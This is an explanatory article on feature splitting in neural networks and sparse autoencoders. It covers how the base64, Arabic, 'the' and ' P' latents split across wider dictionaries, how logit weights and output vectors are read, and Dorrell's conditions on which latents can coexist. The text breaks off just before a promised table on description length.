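# Feature splitting in neural networks and how specialised sub-features interact through their output weights

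## Detectors, output weights and sparse dictionaries

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower detectors replace one broad detector, either in a neural network or in a tool for interpreting one. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script". A *detector* is any unit that responds to a feature. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known example in *Towards Monosemanticity*. When they enlarged their tool, one detector for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, became three.

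Detectors that come from the same split are called siblings. Siblings may suppress one another or simply divide the inputs between them. To find out which, researchers often examine the detectors' output weights, the numbers that determine what a detector adds to the network when it fires. These weights are easy to misread because the term "output weights" refers to three different objects, and because several unrelated arrangements can make two detectors look as if they suppress each other.

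### How a neuron reads and writes

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture of current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It starts as a learned code for the token, and each layer adds its output to it. Whatever a layer adds stays in the vector unless a later layer subtracts it.

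Attention layers move information from one token to another. The remaining layers, called MLP layers, consist of neurons. A neuron has a vector of input weights, w_in, and a vector of output weights, w_out, each as long as the residual stream x. It works in two steps:

a = ReLU(w_in · x + b)

contribution to the stream = a × w_out

The dot product w_in · x multiplies matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results, so it is large when x points the way w_in does. The constant b shifts the threshold. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If w_in · x is 3 and b is −1, the neuron fires with activation 2 and adds twice w_out to the stream; if w_in · x is 0.5, it adds nothing. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the output of a whole MLP layer as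 the sum of each neuron's activation times its w_out, so each neuron's contribution can be considered separately. Image networks such as InceptionV1 have no residual stream, and their neurons' output weights lead straight into the next layer.

Llama, Gemma, OLMo and other recent language models use gated neurons, which have two input vectors and one output vector. A gated neuron's activation is Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x), where Swish is a smoothed version of the ReLU. The second factor can be negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that the same neuron may therefore add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another. Its output weights alone don't show whether it promotes something or suppresses it.

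After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. The results are the logits, one score s per possible next token. The softmax turns scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Since the stream is a sum, every score is also a sum, and each neuron adds its own contribution (after a rescaling step called layer normalisation, which complicates the arithmetic a little). Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the softmax's output, so only differences between scores matter. Because the probabilities must sum to one, a neuron that raises only the score of "cat" lowers the probability of "dog", even though the score of "dog" stays the same. Suppression is a causal effect by which one detector lowers another's activation or the score of an output, so a fall in probability alone is not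 enough to establish it.

### More features than dimensions

One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues estimate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, a hundred neurons have had access to the stream for each of its dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on artificial data to study this kind of crowding. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was absent from most inputs, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions, which is called superposition. In superposition, the directions that stand for different features overlap, so a reading of one feature picks up traces of others, an effect called interference.

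*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the mechanism with three features in two dimensions. Each feature has an arrow of length 1 in the plane, with 120° between any two, so the dot product of any pair is −1/2. A feature's raw reading is the dot product of its arrow with the stored vector, and a ReLU then sets negative readings to zero. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the raw readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which recovers the input exactly. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the raw readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, which gives the right pair at half strength. If all three are present equally, the arrows add up to zero, and no readout can distinguish this input from an empty one. The scheme works well for sparse features because they are seldom present together.

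The same plane shows why single neurons are hard to interpret. The three arrows have coordinates (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). All three features change the first coordinate and two change the second, so neither coordinate corresponds to a single feature. Real neurons also often respond to several unrelated features, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. For example, one neuron in the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

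Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, though. Shi and colleagues start with two features at right angles, each represented by its own neuron, and rotate both by 45°. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the feature directions remain at right angles and no information is lost. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The average prediction error is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even though the model has no superposition.

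### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are directions that need not line up with neurons, one way to find them is to learn a new set of detectors. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds another network's activations from a few active units at a time. For an activation vector x it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one latent. A latent has an encoder vector, its row of W_enc, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector d, its column of W_dec, which it contributes to the reconstruction x̂ in proportion to its activation. The latents together form the dictionary, and their number is its width. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, training minimises the average of

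‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i z_i ‖d_i‖

The squared error penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The other term is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its strength. The penalty includes the length ‖d_i‖ because otherwise training could bring it close to zero without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder vector to match. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing every decoder vector at length 1 instead. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proved that the two methods have the same best solutions up to scale. Later designs enforce sparsity differently. A TopK SAE, for instance, drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents on each input.

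Bricken and colleagues fitted dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents to a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues used up to about 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production language model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. Researchers choose the width of a dictionary, so one with 34 million latents is not evidence that the model has 34 million features.

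A transcoder uses the same two formulas as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Its squared error is therefore measured against that output rather than against the vector it was given. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) wanted a sparse substitute for the layer's computation that they could trace from weights. In a blind comparison, they could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents. Results on the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy are mixed. Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders at least as good as SAEs, but a later comparison on Gemma 2 2B, which Shi and colleagues cite, found them worse at all six layers tested.

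### Three things called output weights

A neuron's outgoing weights, w_out, belong to the network itself. Training the network produced them, and they form a vector in the residual stream.

A latent's decoder vector is part of the dictionary, and its meaning depends on where the researcher attached the SAE. If the SAE reads the residual stream or the output of an MLP layer, the decoder vector is in the same space as w_out. A transcoder's decoder vector is also in that space. If the SAE reads neuron activations, as in the work of Bricken and colleagues, the decoder vector is a list of coefficients, one per neuron. Such a latent adds to the residual stream the sum of the neurons' w_out vectors, each multiplied by that neuron's coefficient.

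Logit weights are the direct effect of a detector on the score of each possible next token, so there are as many of them as there are tokens in the vocabulary. Bricken and colleagues compute them as

logit weights = d W_down π L W_U

Here W_down stacks the outgoing weights of all the neurons, π subtracts the mean, L approximates the scaling in layer normalisation, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. For a single neuron, its outgoing weight vector replaces d W_down, and for a latent whose decoder vector already lies in the residual stream, the decoder vector does. The remaining steps are the same.

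In a toy example with two neurons, a two-dimensional stream and no normalisation, neuron A has outgoing weights (2, 0) and neuron B has (1, 1). A latent with coefficients 0.6 on A and −0.8 on B writes 0.6 × (2, 0) − 0.8 × (1, 1) = (0.4, −0.8). If the unembedding columns for "cat", "dog" and "the" are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the raw logit weights are 0.4, −0.8 and −0.4. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Bricken and colleagues set the median token to zero. The weights then become 0.8, −0.4 and 0, and "the" no longer appears suppressed. A negative logit weight means only that the latent favours a token less than it favours the median token.

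The signs in a decoder vector over neurons mean even less by themselves. In Bricken and colleagues' dictionary, the latent for Arabic script has coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons. The three largest in magnitude are all negative, yet the latent's logit weights clearly favour Arabic characters.

Logit weights can also overstate a detector's effect. They may be too small to matter when multiplied by typical activations. The detector may fire only where other detectors have already made the tokens it affects extremely unlikely, or the linear approximation of layer normalisation may be poor. Bricken and colleagues checked the Arabic latent by setting its activation to zero, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Their model had a single layer. In a deeper model, later layers also use a detector's output, and logit weights omit those indirect effects.

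### Four relations that look like competition

Two detectors may write opposite vectors. When both fire, their contributions partly or fully cancel, although neither changes the other's activation. The output vectors of such a pair have a negative cosine similarity (cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors, from 1 for the same direction through 0 for perpendicular to −1 for opposite). *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports many such pairs among latents that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens, in dictionaries for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. But opposite vectors alone do not show that the contributions ever cancel. Dorrell explains these pairs with data that vary along a single line. Because a latent's activation cannot fall below zero, the dictionary uses one latent for the positive half of the variable and another for the negative half. On this account, the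 two hardly ever fire together.

Cancelling can also happen between layers. Elhage and colleagues noticed in 2021 that some neurons have output weights nearly opposite to their input weights, which would let them delete a direction that an earlier layer wrote. Gerstner and Schütze compared input and output weights across 12 language models. In every one, neurons in the early and middle layers tended to reinforce the direction they detect, and neurons in the last layers tended to subtract it.

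A negative weight into a later detector, by contrast, can reduce that detector's activation. The weight is the dot product of the earlier detector's output vector with the later detector's encoder vector or input weights. It is a virtual weight, meaning an effective connection between units that no single matrix in the network contains. Dunefsky and colleagues show that one transcoder latent contributes its activation times this dot product to the input of a later one. Suppose a later latent would otherwise have an activation of 0.5, and an earlier one fires at 2 with a dot product of −0.3. The earlier latent contributes −0.6, which silences the later one. If the later latent were already silent, the same weight would change nothing. Cosine similarity between the two output vectors cannot reveal this connection, because the connection does not depend on the later detector's output vector.

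Two neurons in the same layer cannot suppress each other this way, and neither can two latents in the same ReLU dictionary, because all of them are computed from the same x at the same time. A latent can still stay off because of a feature that a sibling detects. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on artificial data in which one feature occurred only alongside a more general one. The general latent learned to fire when the general feature was present without the specific one, and the specific latent's decoder vector came to represent both features. In a real SAE, they found a latent for "starts with S" that does not fire on the word "short", where a latent for that word fires instead.

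If the general and specific feature directions, g and s, are orthogonal unit vectors, an encoder vector g − s gives 1 on an input that contains g alone and 1 − 1 = 0 on an input that contains both. The two latents do not interact while the SAE runs. Deleting the specific latent therefore leaves the general one inactive on inputs that contain both features, because training built the exception into its encoder. In TopK dictionaries, however, latents compete for a fixed number of places on each input, so removing one can allow another to become active.

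Finally, two detectors may never fire together because their features seldom occur together, as with mammals and fish, or Arabic and Hebrew characters. This pattern comes from the data, not from an interaction in the network or the dictionary, and it barely constrains the angle between the output vectors. Dorrell shows that latents for mutually exclusive categories can be stable at right angles, and at any angle if at least half of the inputs belong to none of the categories.

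Two detectors may rarely fire together because their features rarely occur together, or because the encoder silences one of them when both features are present. Co-activation counts, which measure how often and how strongly two detectors fire on the same input, can't distinguish these cases. "Mammal" and "fish" latents have a count near zero because their features never occur together. In Chanin and colleagues' artificial data, the general and specific latents also have a count of zero, even though the specific feature never occurs without the general one. The two cases can be distinguished by feeding the SAE an artificial activation that contains both features. Both latents should fire if only the data kept them apart, but one will stay at zero if the encoder silences it.

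## How one base64 detector became three

The term feature splitting comes from Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, who studied a small language model with one attention layer, one MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons and a residual stream of 128 dimensions. They trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. No later layer uses a latent's output, so the latent's logit weights describe nearly everything it does.

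"Towards Monosemanticity" fitted a series of ever wider dictionaries to eight billion vectors of neuron activations, with the same sparsity penalty throughout. The dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, which seemed to fire on every token of every base64 string. The dictionary of 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Latents for Arabic script multiplied in the same way, and the paper called this pattern "feature splitting". Researchers had already used the phrase "neuron splitting" for single neurons in small models that seemed to become several neurons in larger ones.

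One latent became three in the sense that three latents in the wider dictionary together cover the inputs that one latent covers in the narrower dictionary. The latent did not literally split, because each dictionary trains separately from random starting weights.

### Letters and digits

All three base64 latents fired on base64 strings and raised the scores of plausible base64 tokens such as zf, mF and Gp, so the extra two seemed redundant and at first looked like a bug. But the most active of the three did not fire on single digits such as 2, 4, 7 and 9, and one of the others did. Similarly, the main Arabic script latent missed five examples of the prefix "al-", and another Arabic latent fired on exactly those five.

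Bricken and colleagues describe the most active base64 latent as preferring letters. A co-author, posting on Twitter as thebasepoint (2023), said it fires on all base64 strings except single digits, which fits the gaps in its activity more closely. "Letter latent" is still a convenient name for it.

"Towards Monosemanticity" checks whether this latent tracks base64 by scoring each string on how much more likely it would be if its characters were drawn at random from the 64 that base64 allows. The latent's activation correlated with this score at only 0.38. The paper attributes this mostly to the score, which also rates hexadecimal strings highly, although those have a latent of their own. No single neuron closely matches the latent. The closest one correlates with it at 0.18 and also responds to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses.

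The authors found that the logit weights of the letter and digit latents favour largely the same tokens, but the digit latent gives much lower weights to digits. According to thebasepoint, the two sets of weights are highly correlated apart from ten exceptions, evidently the ten digits.

This happens because the tokenizer's vocabulary includes pairs of digits, so it always splits the string Bq89mp into Bq, 89 and mp, rather than Bq, 8, 9 and mp. If the current token is a lone 8, the next character can't be a digit, because the tokenizer would have merged the two. This holds even in a perfectly random string, where a character drawn from the 64 would otherwise be a digit about 16% of the time.

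A single broad latent has trouble representing that a digit can follow some base64 tokens but not others. It has one decoder vector and therefore one pattern of logit weights, which its activation can only scale up or down. Its weight for digits relative to letters is the same after every base64 token. With two latents, the dictionary can have a separate pattern for each group of tokens.

The two siblings share most of their output because more base64 comes next in either case. They differ on the tokens that are more likely to follow in one case than in the other. Bricken and colleagues think this shared output is also the main reason related latents have decoder vectors that are close together. From their earlier work on toy models, they expected feature directions to repel one another and end up roughly evenly spaced, but they found dense clumps.

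It is less clear how general the letter-digit division is. The researchers trained a second transformer on the same data with a different random seed, and its dictionary contained a latent whose activations correlated with the letter latent's at 0.85. This is good evidence that the base64 latent is not an accident of one training run. But a match for one of the three latents doesn't establish that the same three-way split recurs, and the researchers suggest that poorly matched latents elsewhere in the two dictionaries may come from concepts that split differently.

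### The latent for encoded text

The third latent fired on only some base64 strings, with no obvious rule. Brian Chen, another co-author, noticed that it responded strongly to ICAg, the base64 encoding of three spaces.

Base64 encodes three bytes at a time, splitting their 24 bits into four groups of six and writing each group as one character. A space is the byte 00100000, so three spaces in a row become 001000, 000010, 000000 and 100000. These are the numbers 8, 2, 0 and 32, which base64 writes as I, C, A and g. Runs of spaces are common in computer code, where they indent lines.

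Chen decoded the latent's examples from base64 and got readable text, usually snippets of code. The latent was responding to base64 that encodes ASCII, the standard code for English letters, digits and punctuation. In the published check, the strongest examples for this latent contained stretches that decode to ASCII, while none of the strongest examples for the letter and digit latents did.

The comparison with the other two latents matters because the check allows some choice in how to decode each snippet. A snippet cut from a longer string may not start at the beginning of a group of four characters, so the check used the stretch that decoded to the most printable characters. This makes it easier for short matches to turn up by luck. Of the 256 possible bytes, 95 are printable ASCII, so about 5% of random groups of four characters decode to three printable ones. Five such groups in a row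 would occur about once in three million tries. The published check also covers only the examples on which each latent fired most strongly, so it provides less evidence about weak activations.

A language model can better predict what comes next in a base64 string if it can tell whether the string encodes ASCII text. Every ASCII byte begins with a 0 bit, so in encoded text the first character in each group of four must be a capital letter or one of a to f.

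The letter and digit latents divide base64 by the current token, whereas the ASCII latent fires on certain strings. If thebasepoint is right that the letter latent fires in all base64 strings, the ASCII latent must sometimes fire alongside it, so the three latents do not cover separate parts of base64.

### What it means to suppress a digit

According to thebasepoint, the digit latent "suppresses digits". The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the latent can only suppress digits relative to some other tokens, and whether it does depends on which tokens we compare them with.

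In this example with invented numbers, the vocabulary has four tokens, zf, mF, 7 and "the". The rest of the model gives each a score of 0, so each has a probability of 25%. The table shows what each latent adds to the scores at an activation of 1, and the resulting probabilities. In the last two columns, every score is lower by 2.

| Token | Letter latent adds | Probability | Digit latent adds | Probability | Digit latent, shifted by −2 | Probability |
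|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zf | 3 | 32.8% | 3 | 45.8% | 1 | 45.8% |
| mF | 3 | 32.8% | 3 | 45.8% | 1 | 45.8% |
| 7 | 3 | 32.8% | 1 | 6.2% | −1 | 6.2% |
| the | 0 | 1.6% | 0 | 2.3% | −2 | 2.3% |

The shift makes no difference to the probabilities. Adding a constant c to every score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels:

exp(s_k + c) / Σ_j exp(s_j + c) = e^c exp(s_k) / (e^c Σ_j exp(s_j)) = p_k

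The digit latent's weight on 7 has changed from +1 to −1, but the two versions behave identically because the gaps between weights are the same. The sign alone therefore doesn't show whether the latent promotes or suppresses the digit. In both versions, the latent suppresses 7 relative to other base64 tokens and promotes it relative to English words. The weight on 7 is 2 below the weight on zf, which leaves zf about 7.4 times as probable as 7, and 1 above the weight on "the", which leaves 7 about 2.7 times as probable as "the".

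Bricken and colleagues set the median weight to zero, which gives everyone the same zero point but doesn't remove the problem. The median of the four weights is 2, so their rule would produce the shifted version, with −1 on the digit. Most tokens in a real vocabulary have nothing to do with base64. If those all had weights near 0, the median would be near 0 too, and the digit would keep its +1.

Whether the probability of 7 actually falls depends on the rest of the model as well. As the latent's activation a increases, the probability of token k changes at the rate

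dp_k/da = p_k (v_k − Σ_j p_j v_j)

where v_k is the latent's weight on that token. The sum is the average weight over all tokens, with each token counted in proportion to its current probability. A token loses probability when its own weight is below this average. In the example the average starts at 1.75, so 7, with a weight of 1, loses. But suppose the model had started out 97% sure of "the", with 1% on each of the other tokens. The average would then be 0.07, and the same latent firing at the same strength would raise the probability of 7 from 1% to 1.9%.

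Nielsen (2026), in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*, proves a version of this for the unembedding matrix. Adding the same vector to every token's unembedding vector doesn't change the model's probabilities on any input, but it shifts all of a latent's raw logit weights by the same amount. The sign of a weight can therefore differ between two models that behave identically. This shift doesn't affect the correlation that thebasepoint reports, because a correlation subtracts each latent's average weight before comparing.

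The same caution applies to a similar, later finding in a larger model. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* describes 114 "alphabet latents" in the final layer, which boost or suppress large sets of next tokens that begin with the same letter. To find them, the researchers listed the 100 tokens each latent boosted most and the 100 it suppressed most, then kept the latents for which at least 90% of either list began with the same character. They attribute the fine specialisation of these latents to feature splitting.

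### How the siblings affect one another

The digit latent's low output weights on digits change only token scores. They do not inhibit the letter latent, because latents in the same ReLU dictionary cannot act on one another.

The letter latent's encoder vector stops it from firing on a lone digit. Bricken and colleagues found that the three base64 latents have similar decoder vectors, and encoder vectors that are also similar, but less so. This makes sense if the encoder serves to distinguish the latents' inputs. The activations for a lone digit and for a pair of letters in base64 have a lot in common, so a latent that simply measured how far the activations point along its decoder vector would respond to both. Neel Nanda, who repeated the study on another one-layer model, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors.

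One detector can still influence another through the text that the model writes. The base64 latent in the narrowest dictionary raises the scores of tokens such as Qg and zA. If the model then picks one of them, the latent fires again on the new token. "Towards Monosemanticity" compares these loops to finite-state automata, simple machines that step from one state to the next, and notes that splitting makes the automata more complex. The digit latent lowers the odds of a second digit, so it should make itself less likely to fire on the next token and the letter latent more likely to. This causal effect is indirect, and it disappears when the model processes text that somebody else wrote, because the next token is then already fixed. According to the paper, the loops follow from regularities in ordinary text, and the model did not learn these latents to work together.

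### "The", " P" and a pattern that is not a tree

Features for ordinary words split too, not only those for unusual text such as base64. The 512-latent dictionary has a latent that fires mostly on "the" in mathematical prose and raises the scores of general mathematical words such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". It also fires on words like "special" and "this" when a noun phrase is about to follow, so one could equally call it a latent for predicting mathematical noun phrases.

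More specialised versions appear in the dictionary of 16,384 latents. One fires on "the" in machine learning texts and favours "dataset" and "classifier". A latent for abstract algebra and topology favours "quotient" and "subgroup", and another for gravitation and field theory favours "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". The outputs of these latents overlap less than those of the base64 latents. They all predict nouns, but their top nouns differ. One of the wider dictionaries has more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context.

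The token " P", a capital P with a space before it, presented the opposite puzzle to base64. The tokenizer produces it when it splits words such as " Pattern" into " P" and "attern". In the narrow dictionaries, one latent seemed to fire on every " P" whatever the context, and many other tokens had a similar latent. This was strange because a model can learn which tokens tend to follow " P" without using its MLP layer. Wider dictionaries contained many " P" latents, each for a different context and with different effects on the next token. The paper concluded that the model had never learned a general " P" detector in its neurons, and that the narrow dictionary had merged many specific ones into a single latent.

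The narrow latents may reflect the data alone, since a dictionary fitted to a transformer with randomly shuffled weights also contained many latents for single tokens. The finer " P" latents are harder to explain this way. SAE training never uses the weights that lead from the neurons to the output, so if the latents' effects on the next token make sense in context, the network must be responsible.

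Bricken and colleagues found that their mathematics and physics latents merged as well as split on the way to finer ones, so the links between them did not form a family tree. They linked latents from different dictionaries when their activations overlapped enough, using masked cosine similarity, which compares two latents only on tokens where one of them fires. As an example of merging, a narrow dictionary might have one latent for "the" and another for physics, and a latent for "the" in physics in a wider dictionary would then descend from both. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would arrive at a definite set of "true features", but the path to it would not be one of repeated subdivision.

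It is harder to explain why a latent for "the" in physics exists at all, since a network could represent "the" and physics separately and combine them. Bricken and colleagues see two possible explanations. One is that the dictionary creates the combination, because the sparsity penalty favours one active latent over two. The other is that the network itself benefits from a dedicated detector. If it handled "the" and physics separately, the score of each possible next token would be the sum of one term for how likely it is after "the" and another for how likely it is in physics. A word such as "spacetime" might follow "the" in physics texts more often than that sum implies, and only a detector for the combination could supply the difference. They think the second explanation is at least partly right.

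Dorrell attributes much more of the splitting to the dictionary. A network could well have a general base64 feature alongside a more specific one for base64 that encodes ASCII. Dorrell argues that sparse dictionary learning would break up such a hierarchy even if the network contained one, so the disappearance of the general latent in a larger dictionary isn't evidence that the network lacks a general feature.

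## Why a sparse dictionary divides a concept

Splitting can lower an SAE's training loss without improving its reconstruction. Suppose a layer represents feature A along (1, 0) and feature B along (0, 1), and an input contains both at strength 1, so its activation vector is (1, 1). Two latents with output vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstruct it exactly by firing at 1 each, which adds 2 to the sparsity penalty. A single latent with the unit-length output vector (0.71, 0.71) also reconstructs it exactly, but it fires at 1.41 and so adds only 1.41 to the penalty.

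The same holds for any vector x. If output vectors of length 1, each multiplied by its activation, add up to x, the activations must sum to at least the length of x, just as a route with bends is longer than a straight line. The sum equals the length of x only when every latent that fires points along x. A TopK SAE doesn't penalise activations, but it limits how many latents can fire, and the diagonal latent takes up one place while separate latents for A and B take up two.

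A ReLU encoder can carry out this division if the "A only" latent has the encoder vector (1, −1), the "B only" latent has (−1, 1), and the "A and B" latent has (1, 1) with a bias of −1. Each of the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) then activates exactly one latent. The negative entries keep the "A only" and "B only" latents at zero on (1, 1). However, this arrangement depends on the features having fixed strength, and none of the three latents activates on (0.5, 0.5), for example.

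In a dictionary of limited width, a latent for a combination displaces another latent. Suppose two latents already represent A and B, there is room for one more, and λ is 0.1. A latent for a third feature C, at right angles to both, would cut the loss on inputs that contain C from 1 to about 0.10. A diagonal latent would cut the loss on inputs that contain both A and B from about 0.20 to 0.14. The diagonal latent therefore reduces the average loss more if A and B occur together more than about 16 times as often as C. As a result, a dictionary may have a latent for a common combination and none for a rare feature.

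### Which latents can coexist

Dorrell worked out what must hold between the latents of any dictionary that has reached a local optimum, where no small change lowers the loss. For latents k and j, let θ be the angle between their output vectors and m_j the average activation of j over all inputs. The condition on the pair is

1 − cos θ ≤ (highest activation of j while k is off) / m_j

Splitting a concept can lower the sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction. Let k be a "dog" latent and j a "labrador" latent, with output vectors of length 1 separated by an angle θ. Suppose we lower the dog latent's activation on every input by a small fraction ε of the labrador latent's activation, and add ε times the dog output vector to the labrador output vector. The reconstruction stays the same because the labrador latent now supplies the amount removed from the dog latent's output. The dog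 latent's average activation falls by ε m_j, where m_j is the labrador latent's average activation, and this lowers the penalty by the same amount. The labrador output vector becomes longer by about ε cos θ, which adds about ε m_j cos θ to the penalty. The penalty therefore falls by about ε m_j (1 − cos θ), which is positive unless the two vectors point the same way.

The requirement that activations stay at or above zero can block the swap. If the labrador latent sometimes fires while the dog latent is off, the swap would make the dog latent's activation negative on those inputs. Adding a constant to that activation on every input prevents this, and the SAE's bias can cancel the constant's effect on the reconstruction, but the higher activation increases the penalty. The pair is stable when this increase is at least as large as the reduction in penalty from the swap.

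All labradors are dogs, so the labrador latent never fires while the dog latent is off, and the right-hand side of the condition is zero. The swap is then always an improvement unless the alignment is perfect. So at an optimum, a parent and a child cannot both keep their own latents. One stable alternative is a separate latent for each breed, with no general one. Another is absorption, where the general latent does not fire on labradors. Dorrell regards absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "a dog of none of the other listed kinds".

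A pair fails only if the hierarchy is strict. Suppose the labrador latent fires on 1% of inputs, always at strength 1, so m_j is 0.01. If it fires even once while the dog latent is off, the right-hand side becomes 100, while the left-hand side cannot exceed 2.

Dorrell's full condition covers all the other latents at once. For each latent k, take the inputs on which it is off and divide every other latent's activation by its average. Some weighted average of the resulting lists must equal the list of values 1 − cos θ. For mutually exclusive categories this reduces to

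Σ_{j≠k} q_j (1 − cos θ_kj) ≤ 1

where q_j is the share of inputs in category j and at least some inputs belong to no category. If 20% of inputs concern mammals, 10% fish and 10% birds, the sum for the mammal latent is 0.2 when the output vectors are at right angles. It is 0.3 for the other two. Even if every other vector pointed the opposite way from the latent in question, these sums would only double, so all three latents are stable. Independent sparse features also pass easily, because each goes through its full range of values while the other is absent.

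If a narrow dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, the dog latent's output vector must include some of the labrador direction, even if the network stores the dog and labrador features at right angles. The output vector of a broad latent in a narrow dictionary is therefore an unreliable estimate of the general feature's direction.

The same theory describes an encoder in which siblings really do suppress one another. For output vectors of length 1, the best activations satisfy

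z_k = ReLU(d_k · x − Σ_{j≠k} (d_k · d_j) z_j − threshold)

Here x is the activation vector after subtracting the SAE's bias. Suppose two siblings have output vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.8, and the input lies along the first, with length 1. Ignoring the threshold, the input alone would activate the second sibling at 0.8. But the first activates at 1 and subtracts 0.8 × 1 from the second's input, so the second stays off. In this encoder, one could calculate the strength of suppression directly from the output vectors. A standard SAE has no such connections between features, and its encoder vectors can only approximate the effect, except in special cases such as output vectors at right angles.

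### The test on GPT-2 small

Dorrell checked the pairwise condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents, which other researchers had trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 8. On about 65,000 tokens of OpenWebText, the collection of web pages used to train the SAE, roughly 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5% of tokens. None of the 14 million ordered pairs among them violated the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% raised the totals to 8,800 latents and 77 million pairs, again with no violations.

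When the same SAE processed unfamiliar data, violations appeared on French Wikipedia, German Wikipedia and computer code, but not on English Wikipedia. One latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French Wikipedia it fires very widely, including every time a latent for words like "as" fires, which makes it a parent of that latent. In Python code, a latent for stray spaces in prose became the parent of a latent for islands and beaches, because both fire on indentation. On OpenWebText, these two latents never fired together.

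Moving the SAE to other layers of GPT-2 had a similar effect. Dorrell found 22 violating pairs at layer 6 and 146 at layer 4, but none at layers 7 or 9.

Ordinary text is full of strict hierarchies, so the absence of any between latents on the training distribution is striking, and the failures elsewhere show that not every dictionary satisfies the condition. But the test is lenient, because a pair can pass if the child fires without the parent on a single token, as noisy latents often will. Even the lower cutoff excludes almost two thirds of the dictionary, including the rarest latents, where one would look for the most specific children. Dorrell also tested larger sets of up to 100 latents and found no violation on OpenWebText, but did so for only 25 target latents.

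Dorrell acknowledges that the theory has limits. Its conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can meet them without being optimal. They apply to ideal sparse codes, not to the codes a particular encoder can compute. It is also unclear whether networks store information as sums of sparse directions.

### The limit of a very wide dictionary

If an input activates two latents that point in different directions, a third latent aimed straight at that input would reduce the penalty, as in the (1, 1) example. With no limit on width, adding latents this way ends when each input activates a single latent that points at it from the SAE's bias vector. Inputs can share a latent only if they lie on the same ray starting at the bias. Dorrell shows that when the penalty is small, the best bias is the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all inputs.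 Inputs close enough to this point need no latent.

Splitting can therefore end, and the number of rays determines where. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on two-dimensional data in the shape of a cross, only four latents ever fired, one for each arm. Language model activations are unlikely to be so tidy. If almost every context gives a slightly different direction, the limit is close to one latent per data point. Real dictionaries are far below this limit. The widest one that Bricken and colleagues trained had one latent for roughly every 60,000 training vectors.

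This is relevant to their conjecture about "true features". According to Dorrell, an unlimited dictionary would end up listing the directions in the data. Those directions would match the true features if each input contained a single one-dimensional feature, but a typical activation contains many features at once.

### When "A and B" is worth a latent

Adding a latent for a combination of features always improves sparsity, so sparsity can't be used to identify which combinations are useful. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) proposed using description length instead in *Interpretability as Compression*. They treat an SAE as a code for sending activations and count the bits in the message. Each additional active latent makes the message longer. A wider dictionary does too, because specifying which latents are active takes more bits when there are more to choose from.

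Their toy model has two features that are either present or absent. If p is the probability that a latent fires, sending its state takes on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. A dictionary with one latent for A and one for B needs H(p_A) + H(p_B). A split dictionary has latents for "A only", "B only" and "A and B", and needs H(p_A − p_AB) + H(p_B − p_AB) + H(p_AB), where p_AB is the probability that both features are present. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly. The table applies these formulas to features that are each present on 10% of inputs.

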